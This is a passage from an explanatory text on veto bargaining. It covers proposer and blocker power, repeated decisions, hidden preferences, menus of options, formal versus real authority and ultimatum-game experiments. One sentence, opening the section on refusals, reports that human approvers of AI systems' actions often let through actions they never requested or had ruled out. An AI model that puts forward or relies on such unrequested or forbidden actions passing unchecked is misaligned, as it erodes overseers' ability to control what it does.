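An observer can extend the test to cover this by asking how the blocker's wishes would have differed if the proposer had wanted something else. Suppose the blocker relies on the proposer's advice, so its ideal point moves a quarter as much as the proposer's. If the proposer wanted 0.9 instead of 1, the blocker would want 0.275 instead of 0.3, and the outcome would fall from 0.6 to 0.55. The proposer therefore has influence under the extended test but none under the simpler one. To apply the extended test, the observer has to know how the blocker came to want 0.3, which is usually much harder to find out than what the blocker wants now.

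## Whether repeated decisions favour the proposer or the blocker

The comparisons so far have mostly treated each decision separately. This suits a school budget, which expires after a year, so the law sets the fallback again. But a pension law stays in force until another law replaces it, so the last accepted proposal becomes the fallback for the next reform.

The value of refusing an offer depends on the fallback, and each agreement can change the fallback for the next decision. A proposer may therefore seek a small change now because it will weaken someone later, and a blocker has to consider an offer's later effects as well as its terms. In some models of repeated decisions the proposer ends up with everything, while in others a committee member with a veto ends up with nearly everything.

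### Steering a majority one step at a time

Repeated decisions can favour the proposer because majority preferences can form a cycle. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when a policy has several dimensions, one majority may prefer policy B to policy A, another may prefer C to B, and a third may prefer A to C. A proposer who chooses the order of the votes can then lead the voters to any outcome. McKelvey assumed that voters compare each proposal only with the current fallback and ignore what might come next.

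Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, asked whether voters who look ahead can protect themselves against the proposer. In their main example, a proposer without a vote faces voters who decide by majority. The four policies are labelled A to D here, in the proposer's order of preference. The table shows one set of preferences for three voters that fits the example.

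| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A | B | C | D |
| Voter 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |

The initial fallback is D, which the proposer likes least. All three voters prefer D to A, so A would lose unanimously if there were only one vote. If the voters are short-sighted, the proposer can still get A in three steps. Voters 2 and 3 replace D with C, voters 1 and 2 replace C with B, and voters 1 and 3 replace B with A.

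Voters who look ahead reason backwards from the last round. No round follows it, so the proposer can move the policy one step, from D to C, from C to B or from B to A. With two rounds left and D as the fallback, voters know they will end up with C if they refuse C now and with B if they accept it. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B, so C passes. By the same reasoning, the proposer can move the policy from C to A in two rounds.

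In the first of three rounds, accepting C therefore leads to A and rejecting it leads to B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they accept C, and for the same reason they vote for B and then A. Although everyone has voted sensibly, all three voters end up worse off than at the start. They cannot keep D because voters 2 and 3 would give it up for C in the last round.

The proposer's advantage comes from being able to respond to each vote. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead can limit a proposer who must fix the whole list of proposals in advance. In this example, such a proposer could get B but not A.

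The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which requires that for every policy other than the proposer's favourite, there is another policy that both the proposer and a majority of voters strictly prefer. If this condition holds and there are enough rounds, the proposer gets its favourite policy whatever the first fallback was. If it fails, the proposer can end up with a different policy. In a second version of the example, no majority will leave B for A, and the result is B however many rounds there are.

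The condition almost always holds when a policy covers three or more separate issues and everyone judges policies by their distance from an ideal point. A proposer can therefore gain by adding a third issue to a bill, even if it already has what it wants on that issue. The condition also holds when there is money to share out. It usually fails when policies lie on a single line, because no change from a policy between the proposer's ideal point and the median voter's can please both the proposer and a majority.

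### Where a veto stops the proposer

When money is at stake, the proposer can take it from one voter at a time and give part of it to the others, who then vote in favour. Ali and colleagues find that three rounds are enough for the proposer to get everything under majority rule, or any other rule that requires at most two thirds of the votes. They extend the result only to other rules that give no voter a veto. A voter with a veto can stop the proposer from taking their money.

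The same obstacle exists without money when the current policy is already the favourite of someone with a veto. Manipulability then fails, and the proposer cannot be sure of getting its favourite policy from every starting point. The paper's conclusion that the proposer is effectively a dictator therefore applies only when there is no particular voter whose approval the proposer always needs.

### Why a proposer may want a deadline

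The proposer in the four-policy example also benefits from having a last round. Suppose the fallback is C. With only one round, voters 1 and 2 accept B because they know the proposer cannot make another offer. If the rounds never end, A would soon replace B, and voters 2 and 3 like A less than C. They therefore refuse B, and C stays in place.

In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2011) studied bargaining in which one party always proposes and can reopen any decision. They found that the right to reopen decisions weakens the proposer. In the working paper, Diermeier and Fong (2010) explain why, using an example in which three members divide ten indivisible units in every period. The first member always proposes, and a proposal needs one other vote to pass.

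The fallback gives the three members 3, 3 and 4 units, and the first member is the proposer. If they could decide only once, the proposer would offer 7, 3 and 0, and the second member, who would lose nothing, would vote yes. But if the proposer can make another proposal after the first one passes, the third member will have nothing left to lose and will accept 10, 0 and 0. The second member foresees this and refuses the first offer. The most the proposer can get is 4, with 3 for each of the others.

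The second member protects the third member's share out of self-interest, because the proposer could buy a poor third member's vote for little. This requires no agreement between the two members and no preference for fairness. Diermeier and Fong stress that the units must be indivisible, though they can be as small as a dollar.

Ali and colleagues find that, with a finite set of policies, the proposer does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with an unlimited number. A proposer may therefore try to create a deadline where none exists, for example by declaring a crisis or by tying its proposal to a bill on the debt ceiling.

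Which result applies depends partly on what is being negotiated. Negotiations over next year's budget have to stop when the year begins. Social security and tax rates have no such date, so they fit Diermeier and Fong's model better. But negotiations over a lasting policy can also have a deadline, if the parties are deciding now what will apply in a particular future year.

### A veto player who sometimes proposes

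Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, reached nearly the opposite result. In each period, a randomly chosen member of a three-member group proposes how to divide a fixed sum. The proposal passes only if the veto player and at least one other member vote for it. Otherwise, the previous period's division stays in place. Nunnari proved that there is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no member gains by abandoning alone, in which the veto player's share eventually gets arbitrarily close to the whole sum, whatever the first division was and however patient the members are.

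Suppose the members divide 60 units, of which the veto player has 20, a rich member has 40 and a poor member has none. Each member values the next period at three quarters of the present one. When the veto player gets to propose, it seeks the poor member's vote, because the poor member will accept less than the rich one. In the equilibrium, the poor member accepts half of what the rich member has. The veto player therefore offers the poor member 20, takes 40 itself and leaves the formerly rich member with nothing. The next time it proposes, it offers the formerly rich member 10 and keeps 50, and the time after that it keeps 55.

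The poor member asks for something in return for a vote because, if the proposal fails and the rich member keeps the 40 units, the poor member might propose next and could take them. An impatient member cares less about this chance. If the next period is worth only half as much as the present one, the veto player can win the poor member's vote with 10 of the rich member's 40 units and keep the other 30, going from 20 units to 50 in one step.

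Once one member has nothing, the veto player's share can no longer fall. Any other proposer must offer the veto player at least its current share and can take only the rest. Before then, the veto player will sometimes accept a smaller share if the deal leaves one of the others with nothing, because that member will later vote for a proposal that gives it little.

The less often the veto player proposes, the more slowly its share grows, because it has fewer chances to raise the share and because the poor member, who is more likely to propose, demands a larger share for its vote. If the veto player never proposes, the other members offer it exactly what it already has, so its share stays the same in every period. Nunnari's result therefore does not cover a blocker who never proposes. *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players* (Anesi and Duggan, 2015) studies lasting outcomes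 under a broader set of voting rules, but it also assumes that at least one veto player has some chance to propose.

Nunnari's model is thus weaker evidence for the power of a veto than it first appears. The veto player can protect its gains by refusing changes, but it has to make a proposal each time it wants to gain more. It also needs two other members it can turn against each other, as do the proposers in the models of Ali and colleagues and of Diermeier and Fong.

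Nunnari also finds other equilibria in which all three members keep a share permanently if they are patient. The veto player's takeover is the only lasting result if members value the next period less than three fifths as much as the present one, or if both their proposals are consistent with one another and small changes in the fallback cannot cause jumps in what they expect.

### The theory in the laboratory

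Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students at the University of California San Diego, in eight sessions of twelve. In each round, committees of three, with one veto holder each, divided 60 units worth two dollars. Each member proposed a division, and the computer picked one proposal at random for a vote against the previous division. A die roll then decided whether the game continued, with a probability of three quarters in half of the sessions and one half in the others. The chance of another round stands in for patience, because players who expect the game to continue have more reason to think about later rounds.

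| | Chance of another round: 3/4 | Chance of another round: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 160 | 320 |
| Outcomes giving the veto player at least two thirds | 36% | 43% |
| How often such an outcome was still in that range after the next round | 98% | 97% |
| Outcomes giving every member at least a quarter | 23% | 15% |
| How often such an outcome was still in that range after the next round | 80% | 55% |

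Much of this agrees with the theory. Veto players rarely lost a large share once they had it, and their average share rose over the rounds, though more slowly in the games that were more likely to continue. When veto players' own proposals passed in those games, they gained an average of 7.7 units and the member who supported them gained 9.0. In the other games, the veto players gained 12.8 units and the supporting member 5.8.

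In equilibrium, the next proposer should break up the fairly equal divisions at once, but most of them survived, especially when the game was more likely to continue. The games were short, with an expected length of four rounds in one condition and two in the other, so they give good evidence about single steps but little about where a committee would end up after many years.

*Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (2025) offers a reason why equal divisions might last. In Sethi and Verriest's model, the veto player cannot always take everything, because the other two members protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares, much as Diermeier and Fong's voters do. The result holds in the only equilibrium that meets several conditions, including coalition-proofness, which broadly means that no group of members could do better by changing their plans together.

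Sethi and Verriest also find that a veto and a greater chance to propose can substitute for each other. A veto player may sometimes gain by letting the others propose more often, because this can break up their cooperation. Sethi and Verriest report that their model fits existing experimental data better than earlier models do. It would explain behaviour such as the survival of equal divisions in Nunnari's patient committees, though the model was compared with the data only after they had been collected. The veto player here still faces two other members.

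### One proposer and one blocker

With only two parties, neither can offer a third party a share in return for its vote. If both had to agree to any change in how they divided a fixed sum, no change would pass, because one party's gain would be the other's loss.

In the running example, the proposer wants 1, the blocker wants 0.3 and the fallback is 0, so a change can help both parties at first, and they agree on 0.6. This becomes the new fallback. Because it lies between the two ideal points, neither party can move it, and the outcome stays at 0.6 even if the proposer can make a new offer every day.

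Looking ahead does not help the blocker here. If it refused 0.6 in the hope of a better offer, the fallback would still be 0 and the proposer would be in the same position as before. Adding more issues would not let the proposer go further either, because once the parties reach a point where one can gain only at the other's expense, one of them will refuse any move away from it.

An outside event can start the process again. If neither party plans for later events, the next offer is 0.7 when rising costs or neglect push the fallback to −0.1, and 0.5 when an event pushes it only to 0.1. An event that moves the fallback to 0.4 or 0.8 changes the outcome permanently. If the roles were reversed, the party that wants 0.3 would bring the outcome back to 0.3 after every fall below it.

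Even a future right to propose would help the blocker now. Suppose the blocker will become the proposer after the first round, and values each round at half the one before. If it refuses the first offer, the outcome is 0 for one round, a loss of 0.3, and it can then propose 0.3, which the other party will accept. If it accepts, the offer stays in place in every round, and its total loss is twice the distance between the offer and 0.3. It will therefore accept no more than 0.45, and the first proposer will offer that instead of 0.6.

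### Separate decisions and the value of holding out

Many long-term pairs face a series of separate decisions, each with its own fallback, and a blocker who never proposes may then do better. Suppose the two parties consider a new project every year, each with a fallback of 0, and the blocker refuses every offer above 0.3. If it ever accepted one, the proposer would expect it to do so again and would offer 0.6 from then on.

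The blocker would gain now by accepting an offer of 0.4, which is only 0.1 from its ideal point, while the fallback is 0.3 away. But accepting would leave it 0.3 worse off on every later project. If it values each year at least half as much as the one before, it does better to refuse any offer above 0.3, and a proposer who understands this will offer 0.3. The blocker could not credibly promise to refuse such offers in a single decision, but the later projects give it a reason to keep its word. A lasting policy gives it no such reason, because the first agreement settles the matter.

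This is only one possible pattern, since offers of 0.6 every year are also an equilibrium. It also requires that no project is known to be the last. If one were, the blocker would gain nothing by holding out in the final year and would accept 0.6. It would then have no reason to hold out the year before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year. A deadline therefore also helps the proposer against a single blocker, though for a different reason than in the four-policy example.

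Expiry dates can turn a lasting policy into a series of separate decisions. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to end in 2010, and Congress then extended them to 2012. Ali and colleagues note that Senator Dianne Feinstein called the expiry provisions critical to her support for the original bill because they would let Congress revisit it. In the standing example, if a blocker agrees to 0.6 for one year, the fallback then returns to 0 and the blocker regains the chance to hold out.

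A continuing relationship can also make a blocker more willing to give way. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), two parties take turns to propose, and each can let a proposal pass without supporting it. A party that vetoes a proposal takes a loss, and its veto can also end future cooperation. If that loss is 0.5 and the next round is worth 0.8 as much as the present one, a party will let through a demand that makes it up to 0.9 worse off, compared with 0.5 without the threat of ending cooperation. That threat may not be believable, though, because after a veto the proposer would do better to make a modest offer than to end cooperation, unless something prevents it from changing its demand.

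Van Elteren and Kleshnina also examined working papers from the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where each state with decision-making rights can block a measure. They compared 366 papers that proposed either changing an existing arrangement or creating a new one. The meeting adopted 80 percent of state-submitted proposals for changes, but only 38 percent of those for new arrangements. This suggests that a body whose members hold vetoes can keep adjusting what it has already accepted while new protections are delayed. The comparison does not explain the difference, because new proposals may have been more controversial, and a record of agreement rarely shows whether a state was content or was holding back an objection.

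Which result fits a lasting pair depends on whether accepted proposals carry over, whether both sides know when the last decision will come, and whether the blocker ever proposes. An experiment could vary the first and third conditions using pairs of people instead of committees. Every pair would start with the preferences and fallback of the standing example. In the first group, one person would always propose, and each accepted offer would become the next fallback. In the second, one person would again always propose, but the fallback would return to 0 after each round. In the third, the blocker would propose in some rounds. If offers stayed near 0.6 when the fallback returned to 0, the blocker would gain little in practice from being able to hold out. If offers fell only in the third group, the blocker's gain would come from its turns to propose.

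## Who knows what: hidden wishes and proposals that are hard to judge

In most of the examples so far, the proposer has known what the blocker wants, and the blocker has known exactly what is on offer. Harrington's cake example shows what can change without this knowledge. His two girls just want more cake. Suppose instead that the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The girl who cuts likes both equally, while the girl who chooses gets 80 percent of her enjoyment from the chocolate.

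If the girl who cuts knows this, she can put slightly more than five eighths of the chocolate in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. Her friend takes the chocolate piece because she values it at just over half of the cake. The girl who cut keeps almost 69 percent of the cake.

If she does not know her friend's tastes, the same cut is risky. A friend who loves vanilla would take the big piece and leave her with 31 percent. If both tastes are equally likely, she gets half on average, but she could get half for certain by cutting the cake evenly. If she plays safe by separating the two flavours, a friend who loves chocolate gets a piece she values at 80 percent of the cake. So the girl who cuts does better when she knows her friend's tastes, and her friend does better when they are secret.

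### A proposer who does not know the blocker's wishes

Suppose the proposer is a department and the blocker is the manager who approves its spending. As before, the department wants 1 and the fallback is 0. The manager may want either 0.3 or 0.55, and the department thinks 0.55 is four times as likely. The table shows what happens if the department aims for the highest average spending.

| Offer | If the manager wants 0.3 | If the manager wants 0.55 | Average |
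|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 (she refuses) | 1 | 0.8 |
| A menu of 0.1 and 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A menu of everything from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

If the department knew the manager's wishes, it would offer 0.6 or 1 as appropriate and get 0.92 on average. Without this knowledge, it can safely offer 0.6, but it gets less than it could from a manager who would accept 1. If it offers a choice between 0.1 and 1 instead of only 1, it turns a possible refusal into a small gain. A manager who wants 0.55 has no reason to switch from 1 to 0.1, because both are equally far from her ideal point. The department cannot use 0.2 in place of 0.1, because she would choose it over 1.

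Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, studied the general case, where the blocker's ideal point can lie anywhere along a line and the proposer knows only how likely each position is. They found that the proposer is never worse off for including its own favourite option on a menu. The proposer also does better with a menu of everything from 0.5 to 1 than with an offer of 0.5 alone, because a blocker who wants more than 0.5 will choose more.

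If higher ideal points are always less likely than lower ones between 0 and 1, the proposer's best menu is the whole range, which Kartik and colleagues call full delegation. Any blocker whose ideal point lies in the range then gets exactly what she wants. Suppose the proposer instead removed the options between 0.4 and 0.6. Blockers who want between 0.4 and 0.5 would choose 0.4, and those who want between 0.5 and 0.6 would choose 0.6. The first group is more likely, so the average outcome would fall, leaving the proposer worse off.

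If larger wishes are more likely and the proposer cares only about the average outcome, it does best to offer only 1. If all wishes between 0 and 1 are equally likely, this proposer does equally well with a full menu, because an offer of 1 passes half the time and a full menu leads to an average choice of 0.5. The blocker is much better off with the menu. A proposer that dislikes risk would also prefer the menu, since it avoids a gamble between 0 and 1.

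With a full menu, the outcome moves exactly as much as the blocker's ideal point does. The blocker therefore scores 1 on the sensitivity test and the proposer scores 0, even though the proposer wrote the menu.

The blocker's advantage depends on what the proposer can rule out. If the department learns that the manager wants at least 0.3, it does better with a menu from 0.6 to 1 than with one from 0 to 1, because she would accept 0.6 in any case. A manager who wants exactly 0.3 would then end up with 0.6, as in the setter model. A reliable lower limit on her ideal point may be enough for the department to take away her gain, even if it doesn't know the exact point.

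The proposer also offers less choice to a blocker whose wishes are probably close to its own. Kartik and colleagues contrast this with the usual economic theory of delegation, in which a boss gives more freedom to a worker who shares her aims because she wants to use what the worker knows. In their model, the proposer offers a choice only to avoid a refusal, so it offers less when a refusal is unlikely.

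Menus like these are common. A search committee may put forward several candidates, and a law that authorises spending up to a limit lets the executive choose any amount below it. American prosecutors can let a jury choose between murder and manslaughter, or they can charge murder alone.

### Offers that follow a refusal

A proposer that can make only one offer at a time may learn about the blocker's wishes from a refusal. The blocker knows this, so she may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) studied a proposer that can keep making offers until the blocker accepts one. Extra offers make no difference when there is a single blocker whose wishes the proposer knows, but they can matter a great deal when those wishes are hidden.

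In the example, the department might offer 1 first and come down if the manager refuses. If a manager who wants 0.55 accepted at once, the department would infer from a refusal that the manager wants 0.3, and would then offer 0.6. But a manager who wants 0.55 prefers 0.6 to 1, so if she is patient, she refuses the first offer and waits. The department ends up with about 0.6 whether she wants 0.3 or 0.55.

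Ronald Coase described this problem for a seller who cannot promise to keep prices high. When the blocker's ideal point may be anywhere from 0 upwards, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer starts with high demands and lowers them so quickly that the blocker gets nearly her ideal point, unless it is extreme. The outcome is close to letting the blocker choose from a full menu, even if the proposer would not have chosen to offer one. The blocker's private knowledge of her wishes then largely cancels the proposer's advantage from making the offers.

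The department can avoid this by first offering slightly less than 0.1 and making clear that it will offer 1 from then on. A manager who wants 0.3 accepts, since she would refuse 1 and end up with nothing. A manager who wants 0.55 refuses, because she would do at least as well with 1 in the next round. Her refusal shows that she wants 0.55, so the department has no reason to offer less than 1 afterwards. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. It gives the department about the same average as the menu of 0.1 and 1.

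A seller cannot leapfrog, because every buyer prefers a lower price and the keenest buyers would accept the low price too. Leapfrogging works in veto bargaining because an offer can be too low for some veto holders and too high for others.

The paper's main theorem is that a proposer who cannot promise its future offers can still do nearly as well, in some equilibrium, as one who commits to a whole plan in advance. This holds if both sides are patient and the best menu is an unbroken range that ends at the proposer's ideal point. The equilibrium with quick concessions often exists as well, and the theory cannot predict which one will occur. Ali and colleagues attribute the choice between them to norms, meaning whether people expect a refusal to bring a concession. Oregon's school boards rarely lowered their figures after losing a vote, so they seem to have had a norm that favoured the proposer,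 although the growing threat of closure also explains their behaviour.

Norms matter less when the proposer would do best by offering a full menu and the blocker may want no change at all. If both parties are patient, every equilibrium then gives the proposer about what a full menu would, so the blocker's hidden wishes protect it whatever the parties expect of each other.

### Formal and real authority

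A person with veto power benefits from hiding her wishes only if she can judge the proposal. Judging proposals is a constant problem in companies, because the people who approve a plan usually know less about it than the people who wrote it.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a decision into four steps. People initiate it by proposing how to use the organisation's resources, ratify it by choosing which proposals to carry out, implement it, and monitor the results, rewarding or penalising those responsible. Fama and Jensen called initiating and implementing "decision management" and ratifying and monitoring "decision control". In a large company, managers handle decision management and the board of directors handles decision control. They argued that organisations whose managers bear little of the cost of their own mistakes survive by separating the two.

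They therefore used the word "control" for the role of the party that approves, which includes monitoring as well as approval. A board that approves a factory but never compares its costs with the forecast has ratified the decision without monitoring it. The separation also exists because managers have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, which makes it more difficult for the board to judge what it ratifies.

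*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as the head of a firm, has formal authority over an agent, such as a manager. They choose among projects that look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would be a disaster. Each can try to learn what the projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If she fails, she follows the agent's recommendation as long as their interests are similar enough, because guessing could be disastrous.

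For example, suppose the principal learns about the projects 25 percent of the time and the agent learns about them 80 percent of the time. The principal picks the project in 25 percent of cases. In another 60 percent she approves the agent's choice, and in the remaining 15 percent neither knows enough and nothing happens. She always has formal authority, but the agent has real authority more than twice as often as she does.

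The principal can gain real authority by learning more, but the agent then has less reason to do research, because it gets its favourite project only when the principal has not found her own. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a principal may therefore benefit from being too busy to check everything.

An uninformed principal in this model can trust the agent's recommendation because even the agent's favourite project is worth something to her. Without that assumption, blind approval is much riskier. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, studied referendums in which voters know the existing law but not the content of the new proposal or exactly what its author wants. Voters who cannot see that a proposal is moderate cannot reward its author for moderation, and Lupia identified conditions under which this leaves them choosing between the existing law and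 the author's favourite policy. In the standing example, they would choose between 0 and 1, and the compromise of 0.6 would not be offered.

Easily available clues can help voters judge a measure. If putting a measure on the ballot is expensive, its presence there suggests that the proposer wants a change large enough to justify the expense. Voters may also learn from a reliable endorsement which way the measure would move the law. Lupia found that such clues make voters more likely to vote as they would with full information. If the proposer's choices affect the clues, the proposer also has a reason to consider voters' wishes.

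### Why a blocker may refuse good proposals

Ali, Mihm and Siga's *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a blocker who can judge some offers but not others. In the main example, the proposer has eight viable policies and may offer one of them. A policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the blocker, and the fallback is worth nothing to either. A policy worth 0.5 to the proposer gives the blocker 1.5, while one worth 3 gives the blocker −1. The values of *x* are random, with small ones more common than large ones. The average policy is worth 1 to each side, and about 86 percent of policies benefit both.

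The blocker knows these odds but not which eight policies the proposer has. She has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the offer. Otherwise she learns only that the proposer has made an offer. The proposer does not know whether she can evaluate it.

A blocker who could always evaluate the offer would approve anything that benefited her, so the proposer would offer its favourite among the policies that benefit both. If she could never evaluate it, the proposer would offer its favourite of all eight. On average, that policy is worth about 2.7 to the proposer and therefore about −0.7 to the blocker, so she would always refuse. She would approve blindly only if the proposer had three or fewer policies to choose from.

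When the veto holder can judge only some offers, she cannot settle on approving all the others or on refusing them all. Suppose she can judge an offer a quarter of the time. The proposer's best policy overall would harm her and is worth 2.6 to the proposer, while its best policy among those that benefit both is worth 1.8. If she approved every offer she could not judge, the harmful policy would pass three quarters of the time and be worth 1.95 to the proposer on average, more than the 1.8 it could have for certain. If she refused every such offer, a harmful policy would never pass, so the proposer would offer policies that benefit both, and she would do better to approve them.

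In equilibrium, the blocker approves about 17 percent of the offers she cannot judge, so the proposer offers a harmful policy only if the proposer values it about three times as much as the best policy that benefits both. The proposer offers a policy that benefits both in about 84 percent of cases, yet only about 34 percent of all offers pass. The blocker refuses even offers that benefit both more than 60 percent of the time.

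The table shows each side's expected gain when the proposer chooses freely, when it can commit to offering a policy that benefits both sides whenever it has one, and when one of the eight policies is picked at random and offered to the blocker.

| How the policy is chosen | Proposer's gain | Blocker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer is bound to mutual gains | 1.47 | 0.53 |
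| At random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

If the proposer gave up its choice altogether, it would gain about 55 percent more and the blocker about ten times as much. The policies would be no better on average than before the proposer chose one, but the blocker could safely approve them because nobody had selected them at her expense.

As the number of viable policies grows, nearly all of the proposer's offers benefit both sides, but the share that passes falls towards 25 percent, as the blocker ends up approving only the offers she can judge.

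Up to a point, both sides gain if the blocker can judge offers more often. The proposer offers harmful policies as often as before, but the blocker can safely approve more of the offers she cannot judge, because she is more likely to catch a harmful policy. Once she approves all the offers she cannot judge, being able to judge even more often makes the proposer offer fewer harmful policies, which helps her but not the proposer.

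In an extension, the proposer has to make an effort to find viable policies. Better checking encourages this effort up to the same point, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model it discourages the agent. Their well-informed principal can replace the agent's project with one she prefers, but a well-informed blocker can only approve or refuse, so the blocker's knowledge makes the proposer's work more likely to succeed.

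Ali and colleagues apply the model to the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles. President Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate. Article X committed members of the new League of Nations to defend one another, and critics suspected that its real purpose was to move power from Congress to the president. The example fits the model only in part, because the senators could read the treaty. They were uncertain about its consequences and Wilson's motives, which they could not determine from the text.

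### Broad and narrow menus

Some rules require the proposer to offer several options. For example, managers in the US federal government long had to hire from a list of three candidates, and in several countries a commission must nominate more than one candidate for a judgeship. A blocker who cannot judge the options may pick one at random, so such a rule helps her only if the average option is good enough.

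Suppose the blocker in the example can never evaluate the options and the proposer has to offer two. She would approve if the proposer had up to six viable policies, compared with up to three if it offered only one. The proposer's second choice is less harmful to her than its first, so a random pick from the two is better for her than the proposer's favourite.

A menu of two is less helpful if the blocker has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge it and the proposer has many policies to choose from. With eight or more policies, she refuses every menu she cannot judge, and about a quarter of menus lead to an agreement, compared with about a third of single offers. This happens because a single offer forces the proposer to choose between satisfying a blocker who can judge it and exploiting one who cannot, whereas a menu of two lets the proposer do both by pairing a good policy with a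 harmful one.

The effect of a menu depends on the share of the proposer's policies it includes. In this example, when the proposer has many policies, a blocker who cannot judge them always approves if the menu includes more than about 37 percent of them and always refuses if it includes less. With two options, she still does better than with a single offer when the proposer has two to ten policies, because she can pick the good one whenever she can judge. The proposer gains from the two-option rule only when it has between four and seven policies.

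The blocker in this model knows how many policies the proposer has. In practice, someone who receives three options often does not know whether the proposer rejected two others or two hundred, and so cannot tell whether the menu is broad or narrow.

### The worst case for a veto

A veto gives its holder the least control when the proposer knows her wishes well and she cannot check the proposer's offers. In the standing example, the blocker wants 0.3. Suppose the proposer can choose almost any figure from 0 to 1, and the blocker has a one-in-four chance of evaluating the offer.

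The proposer knows that a blocker who checks will accept anything up to 0.6. If she approves half of the offers she cannot judge, an offer of 0.6 passes 62.5 percent of the time and an offer of 1 passes 37.5 percent, so both are worth 0.375 to the proposer on average. If she approved more than half, the proposer would do better to offer 1. In equilibrium, the proposer therefore nearly always offers about 0.6, and the blocker refuses more than a third of these offers.

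She gains almost nothing in either case, since 0.6 is no better for her than the fallback. Ali and colleagues prove that as the proposer's number of options grows, the blocker's expected gain falls to zero, no matter how likely she is to be able to judge an offer. If she could judge every offer and the proposer did not know her wishes, the proposer might have to offer a menu from which she could choose 0.3.

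She could also protect herself by setting rules in advance. Suppose she commits to approve only 0.3 when she can judge an offer, and to approve one in seven of the offers she cannot judge. The proposer would then do as well by offering 0.3 as by offering 1. If it offered 0.3, about 36 percent of its offers would pass, and she would gain a little on average instead of nothing. Like an editor's guidelines, the rule works only if the proposer believes she will keep to it.

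If she can never judge an offer, she faces the same choice as Lupia's voters. With a fallback of 0, she refuses everything and no money is spent, although both sides would have preferred 0.3. With a fallback of −0.5, such as the half-finished building, she approves everything and the outcome is 1. A small change in her ideal point would not affect either result.

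## Whether people with a right to refuse use it

Most calculations so far have assumed that a blocker refuses an offer exactly when the fallback is better. In laboratory bargaining, however, people often refuse offers that would leave them better off. People who approve the actions of AI systems tend to make the opposite mistake, letting through actions they did not ask for and some they had earlier said they would never allow. Both habits affect who controls a joint decision, because in the setter model the blocker's influence depends on what the proposer expects the blocker to refuse.

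### Turning down money

The ultimatum game is a simple version of the setter model. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. The dictator game is the same except that the second player has no right to refuse.

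*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money, and the other players refused 16 percent of offers. They refused less often when the offer was a larger share or when more money was at stake, so the money they would lose by refusing influenced them.

Some of that 40 percent is generosity. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), a review of more than a hundred experiments, found that proposers gave about 28 percent even when nobody could refuse. The two reviews cover different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the right to refuse adds about 12 percentage points to the average offer. MobLab, a company that runs economics games for students, reported on its own blog that, across a large set of games, first offers were about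 10 percent higher in ultimatum games than in dictator games.

### What a costly refusal is worth

The standing example has the same structure as an ultimatum game. The proposer wants 1, the blocker wants 0.3 and the fallback is 0. Compared with the fallback, an offer *x* between 0.3 and 0.6 is *x* closer to what the proposer wants and 0.6 − *x* closer to what the blocker wants. These gains add up to 0.6, so the proposer is in effect choosing how to divide 0.6 with the blocker.

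| Blocker's share of the joint gain | Offer | Proposer's gain | Blocker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The setter model predicts an offer of 0.6. A proposer who left the blocker the average share from the ultimatum experiments would offer 0.36. The veto would then lower the outcome from 1 to 0.36, so it would be worth considerably more than the setter model implies.

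Even a blocker who would never refuse a profitable offer can benefit from other blockers' willingness to refuse. Suppose that some blockers refuse any offer that leaves them less than a quarter of the gain, and the proposer cannot tell who they are. If the proposer asks for 0.6, it gets 0.6 if the blocker accepts and nothing otherwise, while every blocker would accept 0.45. If more than one blocker in four would refuse 0.6, the proposer does better to ask for 0.45. If refusals are rarer than that, the proposer asks every blocker for 0.6, including those who will refuse.

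In a single decision, a blocker who cares only about the outcome cannot credibly threaten to refuse a lopsided offer. Some people would refuse one out of anger, though, and they can influence the proposer without promising to refuse, as long as the proposer knows that such people exist.

Ultimatum games played for money are a limited guide to how people use a veto. Players can see both shares, whereas a voter who approves a school budget may have little idea how much the superintendent gains from it. The comparison also holds only if the blocker can hurt the proposer by refusing.

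### Refusals that hurt only one side

Güth and Huck (1997) separated these effects in *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship* by studying the ultimatum game, the dictator game and two games in between. The table shows what each player receives after a refusal.

| Game | Proposer | Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refusal hurts only the proposer | Nothing | The share offered |
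| Refusal hurts only the blocker | The share kept | Nothing |
| Dictator game | The share kept | The share offered |

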